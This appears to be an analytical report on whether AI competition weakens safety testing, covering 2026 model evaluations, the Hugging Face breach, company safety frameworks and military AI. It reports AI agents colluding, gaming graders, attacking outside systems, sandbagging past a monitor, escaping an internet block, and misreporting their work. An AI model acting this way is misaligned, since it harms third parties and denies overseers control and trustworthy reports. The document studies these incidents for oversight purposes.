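Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI thought the score might be too high because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it remembered. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests because they had become too easy. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used for the first time in this card, may soon be too easy as well, since Astra solved 99.2 percent of its problems when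 it had four attempts at each.

A perfect score still shows that a model has at least the ability being tested, so a careful company can assume that the model is dangerous and add safeguards. But it can't show how much more the model can do. Anthropic had this problem with a test of its model's ability to run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets, so the company called the result inconclusive.

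Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

New tests can also have faults. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five, without being told that each group contained exactly one. Some trial versions of Astra worked this out from a label that someone had left in the software.

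Models would outgrow their tests even if only one company were building them, but rapid releases leave less time to design new ones and learn what the scores mean. OpenAI set preliminary warning levels for its new biology tests, based partly on a survey of 14 experts, and expects to change them. Competition may also make existing tests less reliable. Amin Karbasi, a vice president at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95 percent, companies could be training on the test.

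### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers look for signs of this recognition in the model's chain of thought. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from a set of tests involving blackmail and murder because its model Claude Haiku 4.5 so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations. Anthropic later found significantly more remarks about possibly being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.

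Apollo found signs of test recognition in 41 percent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5, and in 51 percent of Astra's runs at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the failure rate below 0.015 percent, but tests that a model can recognize may not be a fair sample of later use. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, given so much test recognition and so little time for testing.

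AISI had a similar difficulty when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognized a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But models from other companies had already attacked real systems after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

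OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks was more realistic. Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6 percent of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but only if the models usually show in their written reasoning when they recognize a test.

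The AI race may not be what weakens testing before release. AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take about 31 minutes of work without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly tried to underperform.

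OpenAI released Astra despite this loss of visibility, mainly because its alignment tests showed better behavior than before. A model's ability to recognize tests makes those results harder to trust.

More time before release would help a little. AISI was still running experiments on how Astra's suspicions affected its behavior when OpenAI released the model, so OpenAI could have taken the results into account if it had waited. Testers could also build more realistic simulations. But nobody knows how to make a test that a capable model can never recognize, so even a company with no rivals would have this problem, and each new model may be better at recognizing older tests.

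### The Hugging Face incident

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of the models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened.

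METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

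The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. The company also had a system for monitoring chains of thought but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

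OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using unauthorized messages and internet access. In early July, other staff dealt with an outage caused by the agents, but the leaders responsible did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the system, and testing resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19.

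According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, most of the attack was carried out by a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule that required testing only before release would not have covered it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, and that METR has recorded dozens of other cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. After the recent disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which had been "very low", to "low".

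*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory wait before internal deployment, starting at 10 days and perhaps increasing to 90, because groups of agents and long tasks can produce problems that short tests miss. The July agents attacked about three days after their first message, which is as long as Apollo later had for its entire test of Astra. But the proposal lets companies use a new model for safety testing during the wait, and OpenAI's agents were in a safety test when they attacked. Preventing a repeat depends more on secure test environments and working monitors than on a wait.

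On the available evidence, competition explains little of this incident. OpenAI blames faults in training, impossible tasks, missing monitors and poor communication between teams. Staff may have restarted the tests so soon after the outage partly because of pressure to keep research moving, but neither investigation establishes this.

### Access by invitation

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about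 drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited connections. Some testers also have close ties to the industry or share its funders, which raises doubts about their independence, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026).

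Companies have recently offered outside testers more access. According to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outsiders test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms. By December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access in a four-month trial of closer outside testing, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

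Testers have no right to insist on access, so they would depend on the companies' goodwill even if the companies had no rivals. Rivalry gives companies another reason to limit access.

### Motives and missing records

OpenAI and Anthropic have strong financial reasons to hurry. In September 2026, both were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and Mills reports that they faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. This gives them a motive to cut testing, but it is not evidence that either company did so in a particular case.

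OpenAI has also accepted delays. It slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). After the July attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Both decisions set OpenAI back, so competition has not removed all restraint, although the pause came only after a serious accident.

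The evidence that testing has become shorter is mostly testimony from people who know the work well, but they may be more likely to speak up when unhappy, and some remain anonymous. There appears to be no systematic public record of how long companies and outsiders tested each frontier AI model. Carpenter and colleagues could study the FDA's deadlines because they had the date of each drug's approval. A comparable study of AI would need records of when testers got access to each model, which version they had and when the company released it.

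Release dates alone are a poor measure of how long a company tested a model. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are dated June 9 and September 1, 2026, 12 weeks apart. But a company can start testing a model before it releases the previous one, or spend most of the interval on training, so Anthropic could have tested Fable 5.1 for a long time or only briefly.

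## Do AI companies keep their safety commitments when rivals advance?

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under a rule it had written itself. Each company with a safety framework decides which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards to require, and it can change either decision.

### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI picked them because each could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

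In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can, for example, carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then add protections against misuse before releasing the model, and protections against the model's own misbehavior before using it in-house on a large scale. A model reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Until it has specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, its rule is to "halt further development".

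OpenAI staff send the test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. No one in this process acts for an outside authority, unlike the Boeing employees who examined the 737 MAX on behalf of the FAA.

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's Critical rule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It tightened security around Astra and paused only the work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI can argue that this complied with the rule, which requires a halt only until the company has specified a standard. But because OpenAI writes the standard itself, it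 can end such a halt quickly. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Eleven days after the August announcement, it was still planning the update, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

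Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without meeting any of these conditions. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8 and kept the appendix.

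Such exceptions exist because one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk. A criminal who wants help with an attack can choose the least protected model. If a rival's equally capable model will help anyone, OpenAI's refusals inconvenience its customers and stop few attacks.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose a careless company's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by itself, and OpenAI's safeguards keep its own model's chance at 0.5 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.5 percent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 1.5 percent, the total rises to about 3.5 percent. OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two, but its condition about overall risk should rule out the change.

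Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk nonprofit. One objection is that each exception justifies the next. If a careless company's safeguards rate 20 out of 100, OpenAI could lower its own from 80 to 30 and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then point to two competitors with weak safeguards instead of one. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

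### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The promise was unusually clear, because an outsider who knew that a model had reached the next level and that the safeguards weren't ready would also know that Anthropic had to pause.

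On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped it. The new policy consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses. One executive gave the same reasoning as firm A in the earlier example, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

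Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision from inside Anthropic, went further and argued that specific commitments had been a mistake from the start. Mowshowitz reports this argument in his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but in his view Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

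Karnofsky may be right that a company in 2023 could not know which thresholds would matter three years later. That would be a good reason to replace the thresholds, but competition is a different reason. A promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and it has the most to lose when rivals are close. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise when it would have had the most effect.

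The public may learn more from the risk reports than it did from a simple trigger, but it can't learn from them in advance what Anthropic will do if the risk turns out to be high. Frequent revisions make it even harder to hold the company to its commitments. Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 in a little over three months, so anyone checking a decision must first work out which version applied.

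### OpenAI stops and restarts

Accounts of OpenAI's 2026 training pause differ on its cause and length, partly because so much happened within a few weeks. By the company's dates, the pause came before it formally rated its Astra model Critical. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks. Its August 18 statement gave both the attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model two days later.

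OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. Detection seems to have improved. OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack in July, but when an internal research model got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. However, the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

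OpenAI then paused again, this time suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on October 1, after 11 days. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision to pause on September 25, which would make the pause about six days.

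On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarized by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

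This is the clearest case of tests stopping a release. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers won't want an agent that misreports its own work. A more revealing case would be a model that customers liked but that posed a danger mainly to other people.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also paused general releases and moved staff to safety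 work.

Anthropic had held back a model before, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release earlier in 2026. A limited release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but the developer can still use it in its own research.

Another of the November steps addresses internal deployment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the wait a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait is near the low end of the 10 to 90 days in annawang's proposal.

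The wait delays research only a little if each new model is only slightly more useful than the last, because researchers can carry on with the old one. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. Two weeks with the old model would set Anthropic back by about 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed, the same wait would set it back by seven days. Keeping the rule will therefore delay Anthropic more as models get better at AI research, which is also when the rule will matter most.

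### What the delays cost and who could check them

| Step | What came before it | Cost to the company | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI's delay of Astra | Internal tests of hacking ability | Several weeks, by OpenAI's account | The release date, but not the original schedule |
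| OpenAI's second training pause | The escape on September 20 | Six to 11 days | OpenAI's incident report and later announcement |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | An October release | The model's absence from the market |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Anthropic's statement |

Both companies were still in the leading group in early December. OpenAI described the new security work as bringing "great cost and delays" to its research, but it still released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. How much Anthropic lost by delaying won't be clear until its next model comes out. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes accepts short-term losses, but adds that at other times it doesn't,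 and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

Both companies were at or near the front when they slowed down. The 2026 delays are consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which developers with a comfortable lead can be more cautious. The delays show that leading companies will hold back for weeks, but not what either company would do if it had fallen six months behind.

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed accidents. The second also came amid a Senate investigation of the July attack and reports that the company's agents had misused government websites in the United States and Australia, so public pressure probably played some part. The White House does not seem to have ordered the delay of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official who said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.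 Anthropic's pretraining delay in November is the best evidence of restraint without an accident, and it came after OpenAI had resumed training. Anthropic took this step even though in February it had considered it unwise to promise one in advance.

Outsiders could verify very little about OpenAI's pauses. Anyone can see that a product isn't on sale, and in 1912 Churchill could watch the German shipyards, but a training run leaves no public trace. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the period they reviewed ended before the first pause began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1, after the second pause, but did not announce it until October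 23.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside testers with employee-like access, who could in principle confirm that a training run has not started. OpenAI has made safety commitments to state attorneys general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, argues that the commitments cover decisions such as how soon to resume training after an incident. If so, someone outside OpenAI could demand an explanation of its pauses, but only afterward.

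### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei calls competition that improves safety a "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks a company can counteract it by example. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

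There is some documentary evidence that ideas about safety spread between rivals, and sometimes into law. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. In the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. GovAI says company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

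The delays are harder to attribute to one company following another. OpenAI paused after its own accidents, months before Anthropic put off its pretraining. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass people, but publishing a proposal is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of training. The parts of Anthropic's example that have clearly spread so far are mostly the easier ones, publishing thresholds and reports.

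Companies can copy bad practices as easily as good ones. Lovely (2026) argues in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that voluntary restraint had largely worked in one area, because companies avoided training methods that make models more capable but harder to understand. The Information reported that OpenAI had used such a method for Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which fits the report but doesn't confirm that the method is the cause. If the method gives OpenAI an advantage, its rivals will have a strong reason to adopt it too.

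Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by building ever more capable models, pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He also considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends it because a leading company can push others harder toward better safety. He concedes that a company can also do this to some extent from behind. The more it can do so, the weaker this reason is for Anthropic to stay in front.

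## How strong is the pressure on users of AI?

A developer that releases a model too early does less damage if its customers wait. Armies and businesses can run their own trials, keep using an older model or leave the work to people. The pressure on them to adopt early depends on how soon a system becomes obsolete, how much the first user gains and who bears the consequences of mistakes. AI companies are users too, because they use new models in their own research before anyone else can buy them.

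### Is there an arms race in military AI?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that there was no AI arms race in the strict sense in 2021. It uses Michael Wallace's definition, which reserves the term for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of rival states. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. AI spending would have had to rise by another $70 billion in one year to increase the whole budget by 10 percent.

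The spending figure is old, and budgets are a poor guide to testing. Skipping a test usually saves money, so armies could lower their safety standards without spending more. Scharre worries that commanders who believe they are in a race may put AI systems into service before testing them fully, whether or not the race is real.

He gives several reasons to think that armed forces would take the risk. They are used to accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. They have also cut tests before. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. The program had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. Vortex ring state later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Even the F-35 fighter, which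 took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, went into production before its first test flight.

The V-22's program manager blamed a funding deadline for the reduced testing, which shows that an armed force can cut testing even without a close foreign rival. Commanders also have reason to be careful, because they want weapons they can trust and control. Scharre recommended better testing and advised governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", because rivals might respond by taking shortcuts.

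### Fewer people to check weapons

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within a week. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

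The office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list that year, almost four for each of its 45 people even if they had all done nothing but assess weapons. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, staff said they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

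The Pentagon's fastest programs get the least oversight. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route that bypasses some of the usual steps. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests. The article adds that the office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the cuts and later regained some of its staff.

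In August 2026, two members of Congress protested that the Pentagon's weapons testing office had taken all its public reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

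Competition does not clearly explain the cuts to the test office. Hegseth's order mentions efficiency and the rapid deployment of weapons but does not mention a rival. The office also covers all kinds of weapons. GAO's summary does not identify any AI system that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts.

### The January 2026 strategy

Rivals are much more prominent in the military AI strategy that Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, under the title Secretary of War (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. Hegseth recognizes the risk but accepts it because he thinks falling behind would be worse, which is very close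 to a policy of forced adoption.

The strategy turns this preference into orders. The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Each of seven leading projects has six months to give its first demonstration, and one of them will develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which describes itself as "taking calculated risks", must report every month on how fast the projects are deploying AI.

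Frontier AI models become obsolete quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks apart, so a 30-day trial of Fable 5 would have taken up more than a third of the model's time as the newest version. But an older model still works after its successor appears, and one with a good record might be the better choice for many tasks, such as sorting supply requests. Hegseth rules out models that are "months or years old" without distinguishing between tasks.

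His best argument is that people learn from using a system. He wants to gather feedback from operators within days, and if a clerk finds an error in a draft memo, the Pentagon has learned something with little harm done. An error in choosing a target would do far more harm, and the clerk's experience is little help in estimating how likely such an error is.

Hegseth also says that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a clear leader has the most room to be careful, so either he doubts that the lead will last or he gives caution less weight than the leader in the model does. He also uses the phrase "the AI arms race", which Scharre had advised governments to avoid.

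### Maven and the school in Minab

Seven weeks later, on February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a project for sorting drone footage. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it now combines radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield and suggests how to attack each target. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. At the start of the war, Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarize documents.

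*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The White House says American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

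Accounts of AI's part in the mistake differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and others familiar with the bombing blamed people. They thought the site had probably come from a list the US military had built up over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school, but analysts had missed these signs or failed to record them. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unheeded. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images.

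Bloomberg's later investigation gave the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said Maven had recommended the site and some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. The summary of Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also names AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

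These accounts can all be largely true. People let a record go out of date, the software passed it on quickly, and staff who trusted the software didn't check it again. The evidence is strongest for the outdated record, which appears in nearly every account. The claim that staff trusted the software too much is plausible, but it comes from one news organization citing unnamed people. In none of the accounts did Maven order the attack. Armed forces also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

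Ordinary tests of the software might not have revealed the mistake at Minab, because they measure how well it identifies objects in images and the mistake was in the records. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognized a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center. A more useful test would have been to check a random sample of the target list against recent images. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 checks without an error would still have allowed for an error rate of 1 percent, or 130 wrong targets among 13,000. The sample could easily have missed the school, but commanders might have learned from it how outdated their records were.

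Checking every target was also possible. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so analysts could have checked the fixed sites beforehand. As at Knight Capital and Boeing, the missing precaution was small compared with the harm.

After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report. The software can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, but it still can't correct the official databases. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

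A rival's AI is very unlikely to have forced the United States to use Maven in the Iran war, because Iran was not close to matching it. Commanders wanted to strike before Iranian forces could react, which is an old military aim. The pressure Hegseth describes would come from a rival such as China, so this war is poor evidence of how strong that pressure is.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was becoming more dependent on Maven. It planned to make the system a permanent program with long-term funding, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. The Pentagon also barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Whatever commanders had learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to its replacement.

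### Most businesses are taking their time

In a survey of 2,000 chief executives that IBM published in May 2025, 64 percent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. IBM sells AI, so it gains from a sense of urgency, but these executives came close to admitting that they were forced to adopt the technologies.

Actual use has grown more slowly than this suggests. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The Census figure is lower partly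 because it counts small and large businesses equally, and some employees may use AI even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

Companies that have adopted AI don't seem to have gained an overwhelming advantage. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. If early adopters were taking a lot of business from their competitors, this share would probably be rising.

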